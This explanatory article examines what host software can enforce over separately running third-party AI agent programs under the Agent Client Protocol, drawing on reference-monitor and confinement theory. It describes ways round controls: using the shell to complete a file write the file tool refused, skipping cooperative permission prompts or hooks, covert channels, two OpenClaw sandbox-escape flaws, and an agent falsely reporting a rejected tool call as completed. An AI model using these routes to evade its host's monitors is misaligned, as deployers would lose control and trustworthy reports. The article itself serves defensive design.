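# What host-side controls can enforce over separately running third-party AI agent programs

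## Hosts, agent programs and the process boundary

Host-side controls are restrictions that host software places on a third-party AI agent running as a separate program. The host may be a code editor, a gateway that relays chat messages to an agent, or a company's internal platform. It can decline to start the agent, answer its requests for permission, have the operating system confine it, and filter the network connections, tools and credentials available to the agent. How effective these controls are depends largely on where the agent's code runs and whose code carries out its actions.

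The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives a workable one, a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish the parts of such a system. The model takes in text and produces text, usually on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and cannot by itself access anything on the user's computer. The agent program, also called a "harness" or "agent runtime", is the software that calls the model. It sends the model the conversation so far and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to open a file or run a command, the agent program does so and sends back the result. The operations it can perform in this way are called tools. The deployer is the person or organisation that decides to run the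 system and bears the consequences.

### An editor starts another company's agent

Zed is a code editor whose makers also sell their own agent. In August 2025, Zed announced that users could run Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, inside the editor (Zed, 2025). Gemini CLI already worked in Zed's terminal panel, but the editor received only characters and the codes for drawing them on a screen. To get more structured data, Zed's developers defined the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open protocol that editors and other hosts use to communicate with separately running agents.

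Suppose a user picks Gemini CLI from the editor's menu and types a request to fix a failing test. The editor starts Gemini CLI as a separate process and passes it the request over standard input and output. Gemini CLI sends the request to Google's model, using its own login. The model responds with a request to read the test file, so Gemini CLI opens the file and sends back the contents. These exchanges continue until the edit is done. Along the way, Gemini CLI sends the editor progress reports to display, and it may send a request for the user's approval before a particular step.

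Other agents also connect through ACP. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the developers wrote an adapter that translates between the agent's own interface and ACP. This lets the agent run as an independent process while the editor supplies the user interface, according to Zed's *Claude Code via ACP*. OpenAI's Codex was added later, and Zed says its billing and legal terms are directly between the user and OpenAI.

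An external agent takes little of its configuration from the editor. According to Zed's *External Agents*, such an agent usually manages its own model selection, sign-in, tools and configuration. The profiles and skills that a user has set up for Zed's own agent do not normally apply to it. The editor's permission settings may cover what passes over ACP, but permissions for the agent's built-in tools depend on the agent.

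The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a second open protocol, through which agents find and call external tools. A small server program offers tools, such as a search of the company's bug tracker, and any agent that supports MCP can list and call them. In the usual ACP setup, the editor gives the agent the configuration for the user's MCP servers, and the agent connects to each server directly. The host stays in the path only for tools that it serves itself, through a small proxy that tunnels the agent's requests back to the editor. MCP connections need care whoever manages them, since the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports critical vulnerabilities and data leaks in systems already in use.

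The architecture overview of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) describes the protocol as suited to a user who talks, through an editor, to "a model you trust", and says that the editor gives the agent access to local files and MCP servers. That phrase refers to the model, but the editor starts an agent program with its own libraries and updates, and trust in a company's model does not extend to every program that calls it.

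### Three places for the agent's code

Zed's native agent runs inside the host's own process. According to Zed's *Agents*, it uses the editor's own tools and the model providers that the user has configured there. Each model call, file edit and web fetch therefore begins in the host's code, where the host's developers can put a check in front of it. They can't see what a shell command does once it starts, because it runs as a separate process. That is one reason to run such commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system maintains. Zed's sandbox restricts only the terminal and fetch tools of its own agent, not the tools of external agents.

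Running inside the host suits code that the host's developers wrote, but it would be a poor choice for third-party code. Everything in one process shares the same memory, so a hostile component could alter the checks meant to restrain it.

An agent can run as a child process on the same machine, as Gemini CLI does. This is the usual arrangement under the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), whose *Communication Model* says agents "typically run as subprocesses" of the host. The user's prompts and the agent's progress reports, permission requests and calls to host-served tools all pass through the host's code. The agent's own file edits, shell commands, model calls and connections to other MCP servers bypass it. Because the agent is a separate process, the operating system can apply rules to it that it does not apply to the editor. It could not do this if both ran in one process.

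When an agent program runs on a vendor's servers, the host connects to a program it did not start. Schmid's *The Agent Client Protocol Overview* describes ordinary web connections as the way to reach remote agents through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), and a working group of the ACP project, with leaders from JetBrains and Block, formed to standardise such connections. A remote agent inherits nothing from the user's computer, so it can change a local file only through the host or a tool server that the deployer has exposed, and either can refuse. Neither the host nor its operating system can observe or control what the agent does on the vendor's machines, including what it does with source code it has received. The host also cannot detect a change that a remote agent pushes directly to the deployer's code repository with its own token, and only the repository service can block that push.

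The labels describe only the agent program, not the model. An agent running as a child process on a laptop still sends file contents to a model on a remote server, unless the deployer also runs the model locally.

### What a child process inherits

When one program starts another, the new process normally runs under the same user account. Opening a project in the editor sets the folder where the agent begins work but doesn't confine the agent to it. The blogger b0yan9 (2025) writes in *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* that personal agents tend to hold the full privileges of the user they work for.

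With those privileges, the agent can read the user's other projects, saved logins and the private keys that open remote servers, and it can change whatever the user can change. It also receives environment variables, which are named values that a parent process passes to its child and that developers often use to store secrets. Unless the host chooses a smaller set, the agent gets a copy of all the host's variables. The host can also add variables. For example, if Gemini CLI has no Google key in its environment and the user has saved one in Zed, the editor passes it that key as a variable. Even if the host strips the environment, the agent can still read any credentials stored in the user's files.

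The account also provides network access. An ordinary process can open a connection to any address the machine can reach, which on an office network may include internal servers that outsiders cannot see. The agent can also start other programs, which inherit the same access. UT Austin's *Agent Permissions*, a set of teaching slides on Claude Code, shows how this weakens rules written for particular tools. A rule can stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening the user's private keys, but a shell command can still print the same file.

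When an agent program writes to a file through the operating system, the host editor is not involved. The agent program requests write access to the file from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks that the account running the process has permission to write to the file, then returns a handle. The agent program passes its new text to the kernel through that handle, and the kernel stores it. The editor is another process under the same account, and the kernel does not need its approval. The editor may detect the change afterwards, or show a change that the agent has reported, but by then the write has happened.

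Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) lets an agent ask the editor to read or write a text file on its behalf. According to *File System*, this gives the agent access to unsaved text and lets the editor track modifications. These methods were always optional, and an agent that used them could still write to files directly. Few agents adopted them. In *Client Filesystem Terminal Capabilities*, the proposal to remove them, benbrandt explains that editor support was patchy, that agents would have had to maintain two ways of doing everything, and that most kept to their own. Version 2, which the Agent Client Protocol project says is in preview, drops these methods and the ones for running commands through the editor. Hosts can still offer these services as MCP tools. Version 1 will remain common for some time, but agents are relying less on the host's code.

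### Misled, faulty or malicious

An agent program may read a private key and send it to a stranger for different reasons, and a control that deals with one can be useless against another.

An agent program can work as its publisher intended even when its model is misled by prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. For instance, a coding agent might open a bug report containing an instruction to upload the project's secrets to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the bug report as one run of text and cannot reliably separate instructions from material. In its security advice for Claude Code, Anthropic recommends reviewing commands before approval and using virtual machines for risky work, and concedes that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". If the program normally requests approval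 before running a command, it will still do so for an injected command, which the user or the host's policy can then block.

A faulty agent program may not give the host a chance to decide. In the thread *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, on the forum of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, a reply to a user's bug report describes two defects: the agent never sent the permission request to the host, and it reported a tool call as completed after rejecting the call internally. This bug stopped an action instead of letting one through, but the host could not make the decision and then displayed false information. The same omission would be much worse in an agent that went ahead by default. An agent program can also leave the host out without any bug. Under Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, an agent "MAY" request permission before an operation, so an agent that never asks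 still complies with the protocol on this point.

The remaining case is a malicious program. Its publisher may have intended it to be malicious, or someone may have altered it before installation by taking over the publisher's account or tampering with a library the program includes. Such a program can follow the protocol correctly, asking permission to run the tests, waiting for the answer and displaying a summary, while it copies the user's keys in the background. Correct messages are therefore no evidence that the rest of its behaviour is safe. An altered copy may lack provenance, which is verifiable evidence of the source code and build process that produced it, but a dishonest publisher can supply valid provenance for a malicious program.

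### Cooperative and external controls

In software that builds on Pydantic's *ACP (Agent Client Protocol)* component, the agent program enforces the user's answer to a permission prompt. Code on the agent's side sends the request to the host editor, waits for the reply, and blocks the tool call if the reply is a rejection. An approval likewise authorises the agent to act, without making the host execute anything.

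The policy layer is the part of the host that decides whether an action is allowed, and the enforcement point is the place where something can stop the action. With a permission prompt, the policy layer is in the host, but the enforcement point is inside the agent program being controlled. This makes the prompt a cooperative control, which works only if the agent program carries it out. An external control works whether or not the agent program cooperates, because something else carries it out. For example, the kernel refuses to open the file, a network proxy drops the connection, or a remote service rejects the token. Declining to start the program is also an external control, and so is refusing a call to a tool that the host runs itself, provided the agent has no other way to get the same data.

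Cooperative controls help when a model is misled, but they are unreliable when the agent program is faulty and useless when it is malicious. External controls work in all three cases, but only over what is visible at their enforcement point. For example, a proxy that permits uploads to a code repository may be unable to distinguish a legitimate upload from data theft. The strictest external control is a reference monitor, which checks every access, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to verify.

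The difference also shows in the trusted computing base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for a security policy to hold. "Trusted" means that the policy relies on these components, whether or not they deserve it. For example, a policy might forbid the agent to read the user's private keys. If the safeguard is a permission prompt, the trusted computing base contains the kernel, the editor, the agent program and every library that the agent program loads, and one bad update to any of these can defeat the policy. If the host instead starts the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the keys, the policy depends on the kernel, the sandbox software, its configuration and the code that launches it. The policy no longer depends on the agent program, so the keys are safe from that program even if it is malicious.

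Not every policy allows this. A deployer also wants the agent to write code without hidden flaws and report truthfully on what it has done, and for those purposes the agent program and the model stay in the trusted computing base however tight the sandbox is. Anyone about to run such a program therefore needs to know what it can do where it runs, and what reason there is to believe it is the program they meant to run.

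## What a monitor outside a program can enforce

A sandbox or proxy can enforce some but not all policies on a program without the program's cooperation. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have studied what such a mechanism needs and which policies it can't enforce. Their results apply to agent programs with little change, because they don't depend on how a program chooses its actions.

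### Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described how to protect such a machine from a malicious user who can write and run arbitrary programs. A mechanism checks access to files and devices against a table of which users and programs may access them, and in what way. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Without such analysis and testing, nobody could know that it worked in all cases.

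Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system did not qualify as a monitor itself, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises against it had succeeded. Anderson also held that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.

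An editor might contain the policy layer and run a third-party agent as a child process under the same user account. The process boundary stops the agent from simply overwriting the rules in the editor's memory, but the agent may still be able to edit the settings file the editor loads them from. To resist tampering, the host has to keep that file somewhere the agent cannot write.

The requirement to run on every access is harder to meet, because the agent's own file edits and commands bypass the editor. Only calls to tools that the editor provides always go through its policy layer. For all other accesses, Anderson's rule for exceptions makes the agent program part of the security apparatus, so someone would have to protect it from tampering and analyse it completely.

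A code editor, with the extensions it loads, is also too large to test exhaustively. A host can partly avoid this problem by setting the policy before launch and having the kernel enforce it, so that the editor no longer handles each access. But the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, so even an ordinary sandbox does not meet Anderson's third criterion as he wrote it.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criteria to eleven kinds of agent defence. Four of these act through the model: rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions that the agent program sends with every conversation), markers around untrusted text, and two kinds of training that teach the model which text to obey. None is tamper-proof or verifiable. The rule and the text it should control reach the model in the same input, and the outcome depends on a neural network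 whose behaviour nobody can inspect. The paper's text also describes all four as bypassable, although its table gives the two trained defences partial credit for resisting bypass.

The other seven defences are outside the model, and all seven get full marks for resisting bypass and tampering. Only host sandboxes, formal policy enforcement and a language for runtime constraints also get full marks for being verifiable. The verifiability grade depends on whether someone can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson asked whether the mechanism was small enough to analyse. This difference may be why a sandbox on a very large kernel gets full marks.

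Li and colleagues add that an external check covers only the path it is placed on. In the three command-line coding agents they tested, the agent could use the shell to complete a file write that the file tool had refused. They also point out that a monitor that is a language model reads the text of the action it is judging, so the agent controls part of the monitor's input.

The audit looks at whether a defence sits outside the model, but a deployer of third-party software needs it to sit outside the agent's process. Hooks, which intercept tool calls, are among the defences that get full marks for resisting bypass and tampering. Because they run outside the model, injected text cannot override them as it can override a prompt. But if the agent program runs the hooks, a faulty or malicious program can skip them, so for a deployer who does not trust the program they are a cooperative control,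 effective only if the program runs them as intended.

### Safety properties

Even a monitor that met all of Anderson's criteria could not enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows the limits of mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy, as firewalls and operating system kernels do. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

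Schneider represents each run of a program as a trace, a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Since the monitor has only one trace in front of it, it can enforce only policies that judge each trace separately. It also cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the program might stop first. And it has to act after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these demands are called safety properties. If P is the set of acceptable traces and σ[..i] is the first i steps of a trace σ, then P is a safety property when, for every trace σ:

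σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

In words, every unacceptable trace has a finite beginning that no continuation τ can make acceptable.

The rule "no send after a file read" is a safety property, because the violation is complete at the moment of the send. Schneider draws a monitor for it with two states, which take one bit of memory to track. The monitor starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on halts the program if it attempts a send.

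A rule about information flow fails the definition. Suppose that nothing an outsider receives may depend on the contents of a customer's file, and that an agent reads the file and then sends the word "done". An agent that sends "done" whatever the file contains leaks nothing, but one that sends "done" for customers in debt and "finished" for the rest reveals whether the customer is in debt. When the customer is in debt, both agents produce the same trace. Whether that trace breaks the rule depends on the traces the agent would have produced for other files, which the monitor cannot observe.

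The rule "the agent must eventually run the tests" is unenforceable for a different reason. However long the agent has gone without running the tests, it could still run them later, so the monitor is never justified in halting the program.

A deployer can often substitute a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow do this, and also forbid some harmless traces. At the extreme, a monitor that refuses to run anything prevents all leaks. Agent hosts usually refuse a single step and return an error instead of killing the program, but Schneider finds that this option does not make more policies enforceable. Monitors that can insert their own actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a host could run the tests itself once the agent stops.

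### Events a monitor can only observe

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, since time keeps passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this case by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. One example policy forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can enforce the policy by observing both and refusing the login. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No monitor can enforce that policy, because the passing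 of time completes the violation.

Enforcement must be sound, meaning that no violation gets through, and transparent, meaning that the monitor never stops a run that complies. Both are provably possible exactly when three conditions hold: in every violating trace, the action that makes compliance impossible is one the monitor can prevent; a program can decide whether a finite trace is still compliant; and the empty trace complies.

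An agent host can observe but not prevent much of what is reported to it, such as a finished file edit. Basin and colleagues also describe a variant in which the program asks the monitor before each preventable action and follows the reply. A permission request under the Agent Client Protocol works the same way. This variant assumes that the program asks and obeys. If it might not, an action is preventable only if something outside the program can stop it.

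### A worked example: no send after reading a customer file

The analysis by Basin and colleagues assumes that the monitor can see every action, but a host often cannot. Suppose a company forbids its agents to send anything over the network after reading a customer file. The host has closed every network route except its own proxy, so no send goes out until the host allows it. But the agent reads files directly through the kernel, and the host does not see those reads.

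| What the agent does | What the host observes | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer file, then attempts a send | An attempted send | Block |
| Attempts the same send without reading a customer file | An attempted send | Allow |

The host can base its decision only on what it observes, which is the same in both rows. It therefore can't block the leak without also blocking legitimate work. The same argument applies to each send, so a host that must prevent leaks has to block them all. A more elaborate rule in the policy layer would not help, because the information that distinguishes the two rows never reaches that layer.

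A proxy that inspects the contents of a send can detect a customer's name and treat that send differently, which lets it distinguish the two rows in the example. This helps against careless leaks, but the proxy can no longer distinguish the rows if the program encrypts or rewords the data first.

The general conditions follow from this. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor has observed of a history τ, and let a be the action that the program attempts next. Exact enforcement, which is both sound and transparent, requires:

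- **Preventable:** if τ complies with the policy but τ followed by a does not, the monitor must be able to stop a.
- **Distinguishable:** if τ and τ′ both comply, obs(τ) = obs(τ′), and a looks the same to the monitor after either, the policy must allow a after both or forbid it after both.

If the forbidden action is not preventable, the monitor can only observe the violation. If the histories are not distinguishable, the monitor gives the same answer for both, even though the policy requires different answers. The example has this second problem, because the send is preventable but the history "read" and the empty history produce the same observation.

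Distinguishability and preventability are also sufficient for a monitor to enforce a safety property, provided that the empty trace satisfies the property and a program can check whether any finite trace does. At each attempted action, the monitor finds one compliant history that fits its observations and checks whether the policy allows the action next. Distinguishability ensures that every such history gives the same answer, and preventability ensures that the monitor can block the action if the policy forbids it. The observations must also arrive before the monitor has to decide, so a log entry that reaches the host a second after a send is too late.

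In the example, the host could remove customer files from the agent's sandbox and serve them through its own tool. Each read would then pass through the host's code, so Schneider's two-state monitor would work. The company could also determine each agent's history in advance by running one agent with customer files but no network access, and another with network access but no customer files. This is simpler and more robust, but it rules out every task that needs both the files and network access, including harmless ones.

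Both arrangements depend on how the monitor defines a read and a send. Schneider warns that a monitor enforces the informal rule only if its definitions cover every way of reading and sending, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. A customer's details may also be in a backup or a database export. An agent may have copied them into its own notes yesterday, and if today's monitor starts in the "no file read" state, the agent can open the notes and send them. The monitor therefore has to keep its record of a read after the session ends, or extend it to any files the agent wrote after the read.

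Sends are just as hard to define. An agent that uses a remote model sends data over the network every time it calls the model, and the call after a file read usually contains the file. Under the rule as written, the agent would have to stop after reading one customer file. For the agent to keep working, the company has to exempt the model provider's address, so the rule no longer covers the connection that carries most of the data.

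### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Lampson treated the problem of keeping the program away from all other data as solved. The program could still fail to perform as advertised or leak its input to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad output short of certifying the program, but bad output at least gives the customer evidence for a claim, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. He called the problem of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

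Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read or sending the owner a message. Others, which he called covert channels, use something that exists for another purpose. For instance, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can measure the effect. He also listed a legitimate channel, the bill for the service, which the customer has to let the owner receive even though its amounts can encode data.

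Restricting the format of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson proposed removing the leak altogether through masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service may decline the job.

A host can mask some of an agent's channels. An agent that chooses which software packages to download could encode data in the names it requests, so the host can download an approved list itself. Masking does not work for model calls, because the agent program composes them and a single call can hold an entire file. This may be acceptable if the calls go to a model company that the deployer already trusts with the data. It is less acceptable if the agent's publisher relays the calls through its own servers, because the permitted channel then leads to the party that confinement was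 supposed to exclude. An address rule also cannot distinguish the deployer's account with a model company from a stranger's account with the same company.

Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program. He thought it impractical, and an agent with a remote model could not run under it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. His conclusion about legitimate channels applies better to a bill than to a model call. Covert channels are a smaller worry for most deployers of agents, because a program with a permitted internet connection would rarely have to signal through the load on the processor.

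### Four positions for the check

Which events a host can observe and prevent depends on where it places its checks. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for checking agents' actions before they take effect, compares four places to put these checks.

| Position | What it observes | What it can stop | What the deployer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tool servers | Tool names, arguments and results | Tool calls that pass through it, but not shell commands, local file access or direct connections | The gateway, and the network rules that force traffic through it |
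| SDK instrumentation, code added inside the agent program | The user's request, the conversation, the agent's memory and its tool calls | Tool calls on the paths where developers added the code | The agent program and its libraries |
| Kernel monitor | System calls, such as opening a file or a connection, but not their purpose or the contents of encrypted traffic | System calls of the monitored processes | The kernel and the monitoring code |
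| Vendor integration, a check inside a hosted agent service | Whatever the vendor passes on | Actions for which the vendor waits for the customer's answer | The vendor |

Errico rates resistance to bypass as very high for the kernel, high for the gateway and medium for SDK instrumentation. He rates knowledge of context in the opposite order, as full for the SDK, limited for the gateway and none for the kernel. For vendor integration, both ratings depend on the vendor. The ratings are his own judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible, since code that runs closer to the agent's reasoning is also easier for the agent to bypass.

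The "medium" rating for the SDK is too favorable when the agents are third-party. AARM's threat model treats the agent framework as untrusted, but the SDK puts the check inside that framework, and Errico acknowledges that malicious code could call tools directly. The rating makes more sense for a company that writes its own agent.

Vendor integration has a similar weakness, because only the vendor can enforce the customer's decisions. The specification requires the vendor to wait for the customer's decision before any tool takes effect, and to offer a setting that blocks the tool if the customer's policy service does not respond.

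In Errico's version of the read-then-send problem, an agent queries a table of customers and then emails the results to an outside partner. Policy allows each step separately. A gateway can catch the combination if both calls pass through it, but it will miss the read if the agent opens a local copy of the table. Errico rates kernel monitoring as weak for rules of this kind, because kernel events don't show that a file holds customer data or that a connection carries an email. That is fair for rules that depend on meaning. But if all customer files are in one known folder and every outside connection counts as a send, a kernel monitor can enforce the rule by observing the read and blocking the send.

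He recommends combining positions, with the kernel as a backstop. Schneider's analysis partly supports this. Several monitors working together enforce every policy that each could enforce alone, so a kernel rule against opening private keys and a proxy rule against unknown addresses can be enforced together. The rule about customer files can't be split this way because it depends on both reads and sends. If a kernel monitor records reads and a separate proxy decides on sends, the data can leave even when both work correctly, unless the proxy receives a record of the read before it decides.

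## Launch decisions and permission requests

A host has the most control over an agent program before it starts. The host chooses the executable, arguments, environment variables and working directory, and the kernel starts the process with those settings. While the agent runs, the host decides whose messages reach it and where its replies appear, and can end the process. The host has less control over individual actions, because it usually learns of an action only if the agent reports it or asks permission first.

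### Starting and stopping the process

Zed lets users add their own agents through an entry in the settings file, which gives a command, its arguments and any extra environment variables. The choice of command is an external control, since a program that never starts can't do anything. Arguments are often weaker controls because the agent program interprets them. For example, whoever launches Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can pass a list of available tools, such as the shell and a file viewer. The list applies to every session, and a host that connects later can't change it through its session request. But Copilot CLI itself removes the other tools, so the limit depends on that program working correctly.

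Launch options can also allow or deny particular commands. One combination that GitHub recommends for restricted sessions lets the agent run any `git` command except `git push`, and GitHub concludes that the agent "can't reach the internet". That claim is too strong even if Copilot CLI applies the rules perfectly, because they allow `git fetch`, which contacts a remote server.

A host can use environment variables to withhold information from an agent or to give it instructions. If the host leaves a password out of the environment, the agent can't read it there, whatever the agent's code does. A variable that contains an instruction, such as "send logs to this address", has an effect only if the agent program acts on it. Neither use extends to agents on a vendor's servers, because the host doesn't launch them. In July 2026 the Agent Client Protocol project dropped a proposal for collecting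 agents' activity logs because it relied on variables that the host sets at launch, which would not work for remote agents.

Ending a session can also depend on the agent. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) has a `session/cancel` message that tells the agent program to stop but doesn't force it to. Version 2 of the protocol limits the message to foreground work, and background tasks continue until the host closes the session. A host can instead end the process. GitHub's sample client closes the agent's input, sends a termination signal and waits up to two seconds for the process to exit. A program can ignore that signal, so a host that needs certainty has to follow it with a kill signal, which the kernel carries out without involving the program.

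A kill signal reaches only the process it is sent to. Commands the agent has started may keep running, so the host also has to find and end those. Ending a process doesn't undo anything it has already done. If Copilot CLI runs as a network server instead of a child process, it keeps listening after a client disconnects, until somebody stops it.

### OpenClaw's boundary

OpenClaw is a gateway that connects chat services such as Discord and Telegram to AI agents. It has its own agents and also runs external ones, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, through ACP, as OpenClaw's *ACP agents* describes.

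Suppose someone in a Telegram group starts Gemini CLI and binds it to the conversation. OpenClaw checks that the ACP feature is on and, if the administrator has set a list of allowed agents, that Gemini CLI is on it. It then starts the agent. Later messages in that conversation go straight to the agent, and its replies appear there too. OpenClaw handles its own commands, such as the one that closes the session, without passing them to the agent as prompts. When someone closes the session, OpenClaw removes the binding and ends the wrapper and adapter processes it started, along with their child processes. It also checks for leftover processes the next time it starts.

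OpenClaw's *ACP agents delivery model* lists which of these rules OpenClaw enforces itself: feature switches, allowed agents, session ownership, chat channel bindings, and message delivery. It also warns that external agents run directly on the host machine, outside OpenClaw's sandbox. Their access to files depends on their own permission settings and the working directory. A child process can normally leave its working directory, so in practice only the agent program's own restrictions and the user account's permissions limit its access.

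OpenClaw's routing is an external control over who can instruct the agent through the chat. It doesn't cover instructions in the files and web pages the agent reads. Control over delivery also doesn't stop an agent with network access from sending data elsewhere on its own.

OpenClaw's ownership rules have a similar gap because they cover its own record of sessions but not the conversation histories that agents keep. When a user asks an external agent to resume an earlier session by its identifier, OpenClaw checks whether the user may start that agent, but the agent program controls whether the user may load that session.

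Some settings also do less than their names suggest. Turning off ACP "dispatch" stops OpenClaw from automatically passing chat-thread messages to external agents, but according to OpenClaw, an explicit request to start an external agent still works. To prevent external agents from running at all, an administrator has to disable the ACP feature itself.

Nobody is present during a background job to answer the agent's own permission prompts. OpenClaw advises that jobs with many file writes or commands usually need a permission profile that lets them proceed without a person. Such a job runs without OpenClaw's sandbox or a human check on each step, so the agent program's own rules are the main restraint unless the deployer adds an outer sandbox.

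### Two advisories about sandboxed sessions

OpenClaw sandboxes its own agents, but in early 2026 two flaws let sandboxed sessions start an external agent outside the sandbox. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database dated 3 March, describes the first. When a sandboxed session asked OpenClaw to start an external agent, the new agent did not inherit the session's sandbox. GitLab rates the flaw's severity as high, with an impact score of 8 out of 10.

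The fix, in version 2026.3.2, makes OpenClaw fail closed, which means it refuses an action when it can't apply the required control. OpenClaw can't put an external agent in its sandbox, so it now refuses every request from a sandboxed session to start one. It also rejects any request for an external agent that makes the sandbox mandatory, instead of ignoring the sandbox requirement.

The security company Miggo describes the second flaw, in which a chat command could also start external agents through separate code that lacked the new check. Someone OpenClaw already allowed to write in a sandboxed session could use that command to start an agent on the host if the ACP feature was on and a backend was available. Version 2026.3.7 moved the check into a function that both routes call before starting an agent, and the developers added a test for the chat command.

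Both flaws violate Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every access. The policy applied to starting an agent, which OpenClaw could do in two ways, and the first fix was correct but covered only one of them. A host that adds a third way will need to call the same function there.

With the fixes in place, an OpenClaw session can use either the built-in sandbox or an external agent, but not both. Deployers who want to confine external agents such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI have to do it outside OpenClaw's sandbox feature, for example by running the gateway and its agents in a virtual machine.

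### A request and its answer in version 1

Once the agent is running, most hosts rely on permission requests. Suppose a user asks Copilot CLI to fix a failing test, and the agent needs to run `npm test`. The table shows the exchange under ACP version 1, beginning with the startup steps in GitHub's sample client.

| Step | Who carries it out | What the host knows |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent process | Host | Which command it ran |
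| `initialize`: agree on a protocol version and exchange lists of supported features | Host and agent | Which features the agent claims to support |
| `session/new`: open a session with a working directory and a list of tool servers | Agent, at the host's request | What it asked for |
| `session/prompt`: send the user's request | Host | The text it sent |
| Call the model, which chooses `npm test` | Agent and model | Nothing |
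| `session/update`: announce the command | Agent | The agent's description |
| `session/request_permission`: ask for approval | Agent | The agent's description and the possible answers |
| Answer the request | Host, from the user or a stored rule | Its own answer |
| Run `npm test` | Agent | Nothing directly |
| `session/update`: report the result | Agent | The agent's account of the result |
| End the turn | Agent | The reason the agent gives for stopping |

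The host starts the process, sends the prompt and answers the permission request. The agent runs the command, and the host can't tell from these messages whether the agent waited for the answer. The host could have received the same messages if the agent had run `npm test` before asking or had run a different command.

The Agent Client Protocol recommends, but does not require, several practices to make the answer to a permission request more meaningful. Hosts should describe the operation from the structured parts of the request, show commands and paths in full, and present the title as text that the agent wrote. Automatic approval should not rely only on the title or the names of the answer options. Agents should perform only the operation in the approved request, and should ask again if the command or its target changes.

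This advice works well against a misled model. If an injected instruction causes the model to request an upload under the title "Run the tests", the user can still read the actual command. The advice is less useful for commands that run other code. For example, `npm test` executes a script that the project defines, and the agent may have just edited that script, so the user approves it without seeing its contents. A malicious agent program can run a different command from the one it describes.

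If the host answers a permission request with "always allow", the agent program stores that decision, determines how broadly and for how long it applies, and stops sending the requests it covers. The agent SHOULD state the scope in the option's name, but the host cannot enforce that scope. One click can therefore move part of the policy from the host into the agent. A host can avoid this by never selecting the agent's "always allow" option. It can store the user's preference itself and answer each new request with "allow once", so that the agent keeps sending requests.

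The agent supplies the list of possible answers to a permission request, and that list may not include a refusal. One example command request in the July 2026 draft of Agent Client Protocol version 2 offers only "Allow once". To refuse such a request, the host must return the outcome `cancelled`. In version 1, that outcome formally means that the whole turn has ended, although GitHub's sample client already uses it to refuse tool calls. In version 2, it can also mean that the user dismissed the prompt or that the host declined the request under its policy, and the agent must not proceed.

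Hosts may also answer permission requests without consulting a person. Rivet's AgentOS runs agents in virtual machines. Unless a developer selects the "ask" policy, it approves every request and keeps no record of it. Approval doesn't grant the agent any access to files or the network that the virtual machine denies.

### Whether an agent has to ask

Asking for permission is optional for agents under the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). The protocol's overview says that hosts "control access to resources" and lists the permission request among a host's baseline methods, but this only requires hosts to be able to answer such requests.

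*Proposal*, a thread in the protocol's GitHub discussions, proposes a stricter rule. Its author examined version 0.9.0 of the Python software kit for ACP and found that an agent could call the methods for writing a file and starting a command without any permission check, and that the kit did not restrict paths. The proposed rule would require agents to ask before both operations, or at least before they touch system files and stored credentials, and would confine writes to the project. The author was mainly concerned about agents that also use Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, because a web page or database entry returned by such a tool can contain injected instructions.

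Someone apparently on the project rejected this in a reply, saying that permissions are "the responsibility of each agent" because many agents have their own settings for users who want actions to run without a prompt. If the software kit enforced the rule, people with automated workflows would have to answer constant requests. Another participant suggested a compromise that would still let agents act without asking but require them to attach a permission decision to each write or command. A host could then distinguish an action that a policy had allowed from one that nobody had checked.

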